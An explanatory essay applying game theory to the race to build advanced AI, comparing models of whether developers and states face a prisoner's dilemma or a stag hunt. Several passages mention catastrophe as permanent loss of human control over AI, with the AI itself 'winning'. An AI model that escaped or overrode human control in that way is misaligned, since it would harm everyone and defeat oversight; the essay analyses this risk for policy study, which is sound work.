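# Whether to build advanced AI when others may not refrain

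## What exactly is a developer deciding?

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers call a system at about the human level artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one far above it superintelligence. Some of the people in charge of this work believe it could end in catastrophe, meaning an outcome ruinous for every developer, such as the permanent loss of human control over AI. One reason they give for continuing is, put simply, that they would rather nobody built such AI, but others will, so they must.

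The argument is older than OpenAI. Sam Altman, who co-founded the company in late 2015, told Elon Musk in an email on 25 May that year that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of documents from lawsuits. Anthropic later made a version of the argument based on safety. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, calls the company's work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. Between states, the argument is about power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few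 months behind on AGI could stay behind for good, and that the temptation to break out of any treaty would make the treaty unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him at length to disagree with him.

The question is timely in December 2026 because Anthropic has just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reported the delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

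### What the argument rests on

The argument depends on four judgements: how good it would be to win, how bad it would be to lose, how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be, and how likely rivals are to refrain from building. Two people can reach the same conclusion even if they disagree about all four.

Winning means reaching advanced AI first and keeping control of it. Its value is easy to overstate because many of the benefits people expect from AI do not depend on who builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but patients would still benefit if a rival's system found the cures. The gains relevant to the decision to race are those that come only from being first, such as profit, prestige or military advantage. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard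 Dung and a colleague, argues that advocates of racing overestimate these private benefits, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives. On the other side, one reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that fast progress could determine whether an individual executive dies of old age or lives more or less forever. That gives the executive a reason to want somebody to move fast, but not necessarily their own company.

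People disagree even more about losing. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also quotes, holds that if one side secretly builds a well-aligned AI (one that reliably does what its makers intend), the other has lost outright because it has nothing left to retaliate with. The same reader who brought up old age thought this was too bleak, because the winner would probably not wipe out the loser and the two may share many values, in which case much of what the loser cares about would survive.

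Catastrophe differs from losing the race because the winner suffers too. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that one party can at least in principle get ahead and win a classic arms race, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". In her 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, if people built advanced AI.

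Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems, test them and hold them back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, "better us than them" can make sense, because a careful developer that wins may leave everyone safer than a careless one would. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that although sprinting might break the ice, he can at least do it more carefully than Bob. More sprinters may also increase the danger, however careful each of them is.

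Altman's "almost definitely not" and Anthropic's "coming regardless" are claims that somebody will build advanced AI at some point. A developer's decision depends on the narrower question of whether the particular rivals it worries about will build advanced AI during the period in which it would hold back, and whether they would still do so if they saw it holding back. A developer can be nearly certain that the technology will exist in fifty years but quite unsure what a particular competitor will do next spring.

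### What refraining means, and who would do it

People who debate whether to refrain often have different acts in mind. A developer might give up the technology for good. It might wait until a condition is met, such as researchers showing that a system is safe or rivals agreeing to the same terms. Or it might continue more slowly, advancing its systems no faster than it can make them safe, which Amodei and others call pacing. Here "refrain" covers giving up for good and waiting for a condition, but not pacing, because a developer that paces is still building.

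The distinction matters because an objection to one of these may not apply to the others. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down in the same passage. He also says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These positions are consistent, but a reader who hears only that he opposes a pause, or only that he wants a slowdown, will misunderstand his view.

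The losses differ as well. A developer that gives up for good loses every gain from being first. One that waits loses a lead, perhaps only for a time, and one that slows down loses part of a lead. Waiting or slowing down makes sense only if the extra time makes the technology safer. Amodei thinks it would have helped little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

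It also matters whether the developer is a company or a state. Companies in one country share a government, which can pass a law that binds them all. They may need its help even to agree among themselves, since Amodei says some of the coordination he proposes is legally difficult for companies to arrange alone. States have no such authority above them and must find ways to check on each other. The stakes also differ. Grace writes in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal. Katzke and Futerman (2025), who write about states, assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

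People who make this argument often switch between these two settings, so "they" can mean Google DeepMind in one sentence and China in the next. Suppose an American company says that it must build because otherwise China will get there first. If three other American companies are a few months behind it and it holds back, one of them would take the lead, not China. To defend its decision, the company would then have to argue that its domestic competitors are less careful than it is, or that they behave better because it stays in the race. Those claims need different evidence from the claim about China.

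### Payoffs and the four games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a compact way to write this down. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the example of two states that each consider building nuclear weapons. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that builds alone can take 2 from the other, so it ends up 1 ahead and the other 2 behind. If both build, the result is a standoff in which neither gains anything and each ends up 1 behind. In each cell below, state A's payoff comes first.

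| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by building, so A should build. If B builds, A gets −2 by refraining and −1 by building, so A should still build. Building is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other player does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both build and get −1, when both could have got 0 by refraining.

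The cell where both build is also an equilibrium, meaning neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. The cell where both refrain is not, since either state could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by building. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. This all assumes that the two states choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and repeated dealings can change the result.

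These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Other payoffs can make it a different game, though the order in which a player ranks the outcomes matters more than the exact numbers. The type of game depends mostly on whether a player would rather build or refrain if the rival refrains, and which it would choose if the rival builds.

| Game | A player's ranking, best to worst | Best choice if the rival refrains | Best choice if the rival builds | Equilibrium |
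|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | only I build; neither; both; only the rival | build | build | both build |
| Stag hunt | neither; only I build; both; only the rival | refrain | build | neither builds, or both do |
| Deadlock | only I build; both; neither; only the rival | build | build | both build |
| Harmony | neither comes first; "only the rival" comes ahead of "both" | refrain | refrain | neither builds |

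(One combination is missing. A player that would build if the rival refrained, but refrain if the rival built, is playing the game known as chicken.)

The stag hunt, also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma, takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their places, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best to stay if he expects the others to stay, and to go after a hare if he expects them to leave, since otherwise he gets nothing. In the essay's nuclear example of a stag hunt, two states that can both retaliate decide whether to use their weapons. A state that strikes a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets −2, against 0 for holding back, so it prefers peace if it expects peace. If it expects an attack, it prefers to strike too, because destroying some of the rival's missiles leaves it at −4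 instead of −5.

That example would become harmony if each side's retaliatory force were perfectly secure. A first strike would then destroy none of the other side's retaliatory missiles, so neither side would have a reason to strike, whatever it expected the other to do. According to the essay, no real force is that secure.

Two states are in a deadlock when each wants weapons whatever the other does, and they would rather both be armed than both be unarmed. This could happen if they fear a common neighbour more than they fear each other. From outside, a deadlock looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma because both states build weapons in either case. But neither state in a deadlock would want to sign an enforceable treaty against building them, even though such a treaty would leave both better off in a prisoner's dilemma.

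The plain argument doesn't settle which of these games a developer is in. "We would rather nobody built this" rules out deadlock, and "Others will, so we must" rules out harmony. But the argument leaves open what the developer would do if the others held back, which is the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would build anyway, so "others will" is irrelevant to its decision. A developer that sincerely says it would stop if its rivals stopped is describing a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest between states over superintelligence is a stag hunt, but whether they are right depends on payoffs that we cannot infer from the weapons examples.

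Not everyone who uses the argument accepts its opening clause, either. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping. One is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The other two, that the benefits are great and that he believes safe AI is possible, do not concern rivals. Someone who holds those two firmly enough might prefer a world where everyone builds AI to one where nobody does. They would then be in a deadlock, and would not need rivals to justify building.

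We can't tell which game developers are in by watching what they do, since both sides build in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, and in a stag hunt where coordination has failed. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for those who do it, even on selfish grounds. She grants that it is fair to respond that developers are visibly racing and say so themselves, but her claim is about whether racing benefits them.

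### Three kinds of doubt

A developer may be unsure of its rivals' intentions, meaning what they would choose if they had the choice. This doubt doesn't change what the developer should do in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. In a stag hunt, though, it is nearly the whole problem, because two developers who both want to refrain may still build if each fears the other will. A closely related problem in international relations is the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, and its neighbour arms too because it cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

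Doubt about a rival's capabilities is separate from doubt about its intentions. A rival may intend to build advanced AI but lack the computer chips, money or engineers. The developer then loses little by refraining until the rival catches up, so it needs to estimate how long that will take. Capabilities are also easier to observe. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre or the number of chips in it, but they may see no sign that a government or a company's board has changed its mind. Ash's fear of a rival that builds in secret involves both doubts, because it supposes that the rival wants to cheat and can hide the work.

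Developers may also be unsure how dangerous the technology itself is. During the making of the atomic bomb, some people seriously feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Scientists calculated before the first test that the probability was small. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that if it had been high enough, deciding whether to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt. Unlike information about a rival's intentions, which helps a player choose well within a game, information about the danger can change which game the players are in.

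The risk of catastrophe changes how a developer ranks the outcomes only if the developer believes in that risk. If one developer thinks a catastrophe is likely and its rival thinks the technology is safe, the first might gladly refrain if the other did, but the rival sees no reason to refrain at all. So a developer that has made up its mind about the danger still has to consider what its rivals believe.

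## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would build even if it knew its rival would refrain. So the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if building alone is worth the risk of catastrophe. Grace argued in Time in 2023 that rushing could be the losing move, depending on how much safety a developer gains by going slower, how far one party's investment in safety protects everyone, whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster, how much the danger rises if others speed up, and how those others respond. She did not quantify these factors. Other people have since included some of them in formal models, but the results differ, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what a cautious developer gives up.

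Some of the disagreement is only about words. Vaughn Papenhausen, a philosophy teacher, wrote *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* after announcing it in an earlier post, *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*. A reader of that earlier post replied that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may just mean that what you should do depends on what others do, which is true of a stag hunt but not of a prisoner's dilemma.

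### When building alone is worth the risk

Papenhausen imagines two players who each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. A player that finishes first and keeps control of its AI receives W, the payoff of winning. The other receives −W, on the assumption that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. With probability p, the player that finishes first loses control of its AI, and both then receive D, the payoff of catastrophe, which is a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

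A player that builds alone can therefore expect

(1 − p)W − p|D|

where |D| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. If it refrains alongside its rival, it gets 0. Building alone is better only if (1 − p)W is larger than p|D|, which rearranges to

p < W / (W + |D|).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1%. Hunter Ash claimed that the logic of deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

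In this model, a player always builds against a rival that builds, whatever the value of p, unless catastrophe is certain. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one player builds or both do, so refraining makes no one safer and only replaces an even chance of winning with a certain loss. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and a stag hunt above it.

To see this with numbers, suppose that winning is worth +1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, that both players get 0 if nobody builds, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20%. These numbers are only for comparing the models and are not estimates.

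| Who builds | Calculation | A player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 0 |
| Only this player | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) | −1.0 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−9) | −1.8 |
| Only the rival | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−9) | −2.6 |

With these payoffs, the race is a stag hunt. A player that expects its rival to refrain should refrain, since 0 is better than −1.0, and a player that expects its rival to build should build, since −1.8 is better than −2.6.

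If the risk is 5% instead, building alone is worth +0.50, building together −0.45 and refraining alone −1.40. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, although the values of winning, losing and catastrophe have not changed.

If one player puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the second does better by building, whether or not the first builds. If the first player knows this, it will build too, even though it then expects a payoff of −1.8 by its own estimate of the risk. So the equilibrium in which both refrain disappears if even one player thinks the technology is fairly safe.

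Papenhausen believes that most of the people in charge already put the probability of doom above the crossover. Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10% or more, Altman has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said it is probably not negligible. Papenhausen also cites a recent speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the loss of control over AI, though he says he doesn't know what to make of it. He concludes that the heads of the Western companies, given their own views of the risk, should think cooperation with China is possible.

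That inference is a little hasty, because we can't tell from a probability alone which side of the crossover someone is on. We also need to know how they compare catastrophe with winning. An executive who puts the risk at 15% but thinks catastrophe is only four times as bad as winning is good has a crossover of 20%, and would build even if every rival stopped. We learn even less from a remark that the risk is "not zero". And if the race is between states, the beliefs that matter are those of the two governments, and company executives can't speak for them.

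### How much is winning worth?

The payoff of losing does not appear in the formula for the crossover, even though both Ash and Aschenbrenner rest their case on how terrible it would be to lose. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, building alone is still worth −1.0 and mutual restraint 0, so the game is still a stag hunt. But refraining alone is now worth −5.8 instead of −2.6. Fear of losing can therefore make a player demand more assurance before it refrains, but it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

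The value of winning does affect the crossover, and people disagree greatly about it. One reader of the essay pointed out that the winner might get to use the resources of the reachable universe for its own ends. On that view, winning could be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, which puts the crossover at 50% or higher. The reader doubted that real decision-makers think this way, and that seems right for governments, which don't usually plan on that scale. But someone who does has a consistent reason to build at risks that most people would find appalling.

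Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) that winning the AI race is worth less than it looks. They assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. These beliefs might lead the United States to race, but they argue that if both are true, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy.

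The war could start because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. The threat to democracy can remain even when the AI does exactly what its makers want, since somebody then holds all that power. Both dangers reduce the expected value of winning, even for a state that keeps control of its AI. If they halve the value of winning in the illustrative payoffs, the crossover falls from 10% to about 5%. The argument is weaker against someone who expects superintelligence to bring only a modest military edge, but that person also has less reason to race.

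Papenhausen mentions another boundary besides the crossover in a footnote. If losing is less bad than winning is good, the game becomes a deadlock when the risk is very low. For example, if losing is worth −0.5 and the other values stay the same, both players prefer a race to mutual restraint whenever the risk is below about 2.7%. This case describes the many people who think AI will be safe and that everyone will benefit whoever gets there first, though Papenhausen considers it uninteresting.

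He also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Replying to a reader, he agreed that if the loser's AI could cause one too, the game would become a harmony game at high levels of risk, and a player would refrain from building AI even if its rival didn't.

### Going slower instead of stopping

In practice, a government may be deciding how fast its companies should go rather than whether they should build at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, models this choice. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. In the model, exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other, which can still adopt the technology, receives B.

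If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both face a shared expected harm, c, from misuse, loss of control or war.

| | A country's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| Only this country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
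| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |
| Only the rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c |

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. It also brings the cost c on itself. So it gains by accelerating alone if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a stag hunt, which the authors call a coordination game.

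In the illustrative payoffs, winning is worth 2 more than losing. A country that accelerates alone would therefore gain at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, even if it were almost sure to win. This is less than the expected loss from the shared 20% risk of losing 9, which is 1.8, so this too is a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk were below about 11%, which is close to Papenhausen's 10%. If the cautious country still had a 25% chance of coming first, the risk would have to be below about 6%, because accelerating would add less to the other country's chance of winning.

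The title of the RAND report is therefore stronger than its result, since the model allows either game. Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, and that they could cooperate if both came to judge that the risks outweigh the benefits. The report assumes that the two countries see the risks and benefits the same way, but acknowledges that this may not be true. Even when the risks are high enough, Abraham and colleagues think cooperation would require each country to be able to check what the other is doing. In a version of the model with many rounds, what countries earn from AI along the way also matters.

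The model assumes that both countries bear the whole of c as soon as either accelerates, even if the cautious one wins. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates is therefore no safer and is less likely to win. This is why the model always favours accelerating against a rival that accelerates. The authors say that the game would change if it were more dangerous for both countries to accelerate than for only one to.

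They also mention that a country might do better by coming second, for instance by learning from the leader's work. If B were larger than A, accelerating would lower a country's payoff whatever its rival did, and the game would become harmony. This is more plausible for a technology that mostly raises productivity and that others can copy than for one that is supposed to decide wars.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more firmly pessimistic. It finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium between the United States and China, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. But Root starts by modeling the contest as a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, so his result doesn't establish whether the race is one.

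### A cautious state that can still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the case for caution more than the other models do. The lead authors are philosophers at KU Leuven, and two of the seven authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

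In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. The model also includes the gap between the states' capabilities and a quantity σ (sigma), which the authors describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

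In the formulas, σ sets how strongly an advantage affects who wins, with a higher σ making the advantage matter less. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one pauses, it wins 18% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 32% of the time when σ is 0.2.

Suppose two evenly matched states have W = 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing, and σ = 0.1. If one state pauses, the other gets 0.5 by pausing too. If the other races instead, it wins 82% of the time, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Racing is therefore better if C is below about 1.6.

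If the rival races, a state that races as well has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. By pausing it cuts its chance of winning to 18%, but it also cuts the risk of catastrophe to about 12%, because if it does win, it wins safely. That trade is worth making if C is above about 8.9. The general formulas for evenly matched states, with s for the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe and B = (1 − s)/σ, are:

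- pause if the rival pauses when C ≥ W(1 − e^−B) / (2(1 − s)) − 1
- pause even if the rival races when C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

The results are quite sensitive to σ:

| Evenly matched states, W = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 0.8 |
| Both pause if each trusts the other to pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Both pause in any case | C above 8.9 | C above 2.2 |

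The paper calls these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. For evenly matched states, Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma and Trust is a stag hunt. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps. With W = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Their fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the state behind races because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. For example, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. So a leader can be right to pause even when it knows its rival will race.

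Adding 1 to each illustrative payoff and dividing by 2 puts them on this scale without affecting any choice. Winning becomes 1, losing becomes 0 and catastrophe becomes −4, so C is 4. Two evenly matched states are in the Trust world when σ = 0.1. When σ = 0.2 they are in Safe Harmony, and each would pause even if sure the other would race. Raising the risk of catastrophe from the paper's 15% to 20% doesn't change either result. The difference between needing trust and not needing it comes entirely from how much speed affects the odds of winning, which nobody has measured.

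The authors take this to mean that uncertainty helps. If nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible, they say, neither state can be confident that it would gain from a sprint. But the formulas include no outcome in which superintelligence is impossible. One state always wins, even when both pause. The situation improves in the model because speed matters less, which could be true or false however sure people are that superintelligence is possible.

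It also follows that pausing in this model is really pacing, or carrying on slowly and safely, rather than a moratorium. The text describes a temporary halt, but in the formulas a pausing state wins 18% of races against a state that keeps going, which it couldn't do if it had halted completely. If a pausing state could never win while its rival raced, pausing would give up its chance of victory without reducing the risk at all, so it would always do better to race against a racing rival. The Safe Harmony world would then vanish, leaving a prisoner's dilemma at low values of C and a stag hunt at high ones, as in Papenhausen's essay.

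| Model | The cautious choice | Can a cautious player win? | Illustrative payoffs give |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Do not build | No | Stag hunt |
| Abraham and colleagues | Build at the baseline pace | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pause, while still able to win | Yes | Stag hunt if σ = 0.1; harmony if σ = 0.2 |

Only Papenhausen's model is strictly about refraining. The other two are about going slower, and somebody still ends up with AGI or superintelligence. Their results don't automatically apply to a treaty that stops development, because a state may be willing to slow down while it keeps a chance of winning but unwilling to give up that chance.

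Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but think that it is growing. They point to the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, and to the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since late 2023. This is reasonable evidence that more people worry about AI. It is much weaker evidence about the size of C, which measures how a government weighs catastrophe against supremacy, because a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the same model by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today is a separate question.

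### When a little less caution can win the race

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025), an economist at Vanderbilt University, shows that competitors can take enormous risks even if every one of them cares far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning. In the cases discussed so far, a large enough catastrophe always made mutual restraint stable, but Polborn finds that it may not.

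In his model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown level of looseness it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted technology, so a developer that is stricter than its rival becomes less competitive without becoming any safer. In every pure-strategy equilibrium (one where no developer chooses at random), all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction. How strict that level can be depends on the developer that values winning most, however cautious the others are.

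The crucial quantity is α (alpha), which measures how far a small advantage decides the contest. If α is near zero, everyone has about the same chance however strong they are. If it is very high, the strongest developer almost always wins. With two developers, and with π for the value of winning relative to the harm of catastrophe, a level of restriction can be stable only if

απ / (4 + 2π) ≤ ε

where ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a developer loosens its restrictions by 1%. The condition is harder to meet if α is high, because a small step then brings a large gain.

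Polborn works through a case where the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. He sets π at 0.1, which makes catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. With two developers, the least risky equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe if α is 3 and 41.7% if α is 30. In the illustrative payoffs, the gain from winning is 2 and the harm of catastrophe is 8, because his scale sets losing at zero, so π is 0.25. The chance of catastrophe is then about 14% if α is 3 and 62.5% if α is 30, provided that the technology can be that dangerous.

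Two rational developers can end up accepting a 62.5% chance of ruin through steps that each make sense on their own. Suppose both are running a 10% risk and α is 30. With the illustrative payoffs, each expects −0.90. If one loosens its restrictions by 1%, the risk rises only to 10.1%, but its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 57%, so its expected payoff improves to −0.78. The other then has the same reason to loosen its own restrictions, and so on. When they stop, each expects about −5.6, whereas they could have had nearly 0 by keeping the risk close to zero.

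More trust would not solve this problem. It could help the developers avoid the equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, which always exists. But the 62.5% is what they get even in the best equilibrium, where each correctly predicts what the other will do. At any safer level, each would loosen its restrictions a little because it expected the other to keep its own in place.

Polborn's result differs from the others because caution in his model comes in degrees. In the other three models, a player has to choose between caution and a single risky alternative. To gain anything, it must accept the whole 15% or 20% risk, and if catastrophe is bad enough, the gain isn't worth it. Polborn's developers can take a tiny extra risk in exchange for a much better chance of winning. His result requires both that the extra risk can be small and that taking it gives a decisive advantage.

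The Leuven formulas make it possible to check this. With σ set to 0.01, even a slight advantage usually decides the race. If a state can race only by accepting a 15% risk, it will race against a pausing rival when C is below about 2.3. If it can choose to race with a 1% risk, it will do so when C is below about 31. At the illustrative value of 4, a state would therefore keep to a pause if racing meant a 15% risk, but break it if it could race with a 1% risk.

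Polborn's assumption fits AI much better than a single choice between building and refraining does, because developers make many small decisions about safety, such as how long to test a model or how much freedom to give it. It is less clear that a small advantage decides the outcome, since companies with similar models often share a market and a lead of a few weeks may not last. Polborn's model also covers a shared prize, but the danger is as high as his high figures suggest only if a slightly stronger technology takes a much larger share. Aschenbrenner claims that being months behind could mean being left behind for good, which implies that α is high. If he is right, that is evidence that even frightened developers can't easily stop the race.

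In the main model, loosening restrictions takes no extra resources, although in reality a more powerful system usually takes more money and computing power. Polborn says that if each further step takes enough resources, a decisive advantage no longer leads everyone to loosen restrictions as far as possible.

He also finds that more competitors lower the risk. With π at 0.1 and α at 30, it falls from about 42% with two developers to about 21% with ten, because a small step is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Roussel and colleagues instead expect that more states would leave less room for a pause. They base this on an earlier model by other researchers and have not yet extended their own beyond two players. Polborn's result depends on the assumption that ten developers are no more dangerous than one if all are equally careful. If each additional developer adds another chance for something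 to go wrong, the benefit could easily disappear.

These models call for different kinds of agreement. In a stag hunt, as Papenhausen says, a treaty doesn't strictly need enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, and the hard part is making them sure. The two developers in Polborn's contest would need someone to enforce a limit on how far each may go and to notice small breaches. A promise not to build superintelligence is fairly easy to define, but it is much harder to say what counts as testing an AI model 1% less carefully.

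## How sure must a developer be that others will refrain?

In a stag hunt, a developer does best by matching its rival's choice, but it usually has to choose without knowing what the rival will do. It should refrain if it thinks the chance that the rival will refrain is above a threshold, called the critical belief, and build if it thinks the chance is below it. At the threshold, refraining and building are equally good.

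### The critical belief

With the same illustrative payoffs (+1 for winning, −1 for losing, −9 for catastrophe) and a 20% risk of catastrophe, refraining is better than building by 1.0 if the rival refrains (0 against −1.0) and worse by 0.8 if the rival builds (−2.6 against −1.8). The two choices have equal expected payoffs when the chance that the rival refrains is 0.8 / (1.0 + 0.8), or about 44%. Above that, refraining is better, so at this level of risk a developer can sensibly refrain even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to build than not.

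For any risk p, refraining is better by 10p − 1 if the rival refrains and worse by 1 − p if the rival builds. If q is the chance that the rival refrains, the developer should refrain when q(10p − 1) is larger than (1 − q)(1 − p), which simplifies to

q > (1 − p) / (9p).

| Risk of catastrophe | Refrain if the chance that the rival refrains is above | Build if the chance that the rival builds is above |
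|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | No belief is enough | Build in any case |
| 12% | 81% | 19% |
| 20% | 44% | 56% |
| 30% | 26% | 74% |
| 50% | 11% | 89% |

The last column tests the argument that others will build, so we must. A developer that puts the risk at 12% can justify building on a modest suspicion that its rival will build, but one that puts it at 50% has to be almost 90% sure. So the more dangerous an executive says AI is, the better the evidence about rivals has to be, and a general remark that competitors can't be trusted isn't enough.

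Most of the change in the critical belief is at the low end of the table. It falls by almost half between risk estimates of 12% and 20%, which many people would treat as roughly the same. Two developers who are equally confident that a rival will refrain can therefore choose differently because they disagree about the risk, and neither could settle that disagreement with evidence.

The critical belief also depends on the other payoffs. At a 20% risk, it rises from 44% to 71% if losing is worth −5, and to 80% if losing is as bad as catastrophe. It falls if catastrophe is worse. If catastrophe is worth −99, a developer that puts the risk at 20% should refrain even if it sees only a 4% chance that its rival will.

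The same kind of rule follows from the one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND. Accelerating gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) whatever its rival does, but adds the shared harm c only if the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country should therefore keep to the baseline if the chance that its rival does so is above

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

With the illustrative payoffs and a 20% risk, this comes to 56% if the cautious country has no chance of coming first, and 28% if it has a 25% chance. The first figure is higher than 44% because the RAND formula counts the winner's prize in full even when there is a catastrophe.

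Both rules assume that the rival's choice doesn't depend on what the developer does. If one developer's restraint makes the other's more likely, the calculation changes.

### Several rivals

A developer with several rivals needs all of them to refrain, since a single builder is enough to win the race or cause a catastrophe. At a 20% risk, it needs a 44% chance that they all refrain. If it has four rivals and they decide independently, it must be about 82% sure of each, because 0.82 to the fourth power is roughly 0.45. With ten rivals, it must be 92% sure of each. If the risk is only 12%, it must be 95% sure of each even with four rivals.

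These figures are slightly too high. If several rivals build, a developer that joins them has a smaller chance of winning, so it gives up less by staying out. If all the builders are equally likely to win, the figure for four rivals falls from 82% to about 80%.

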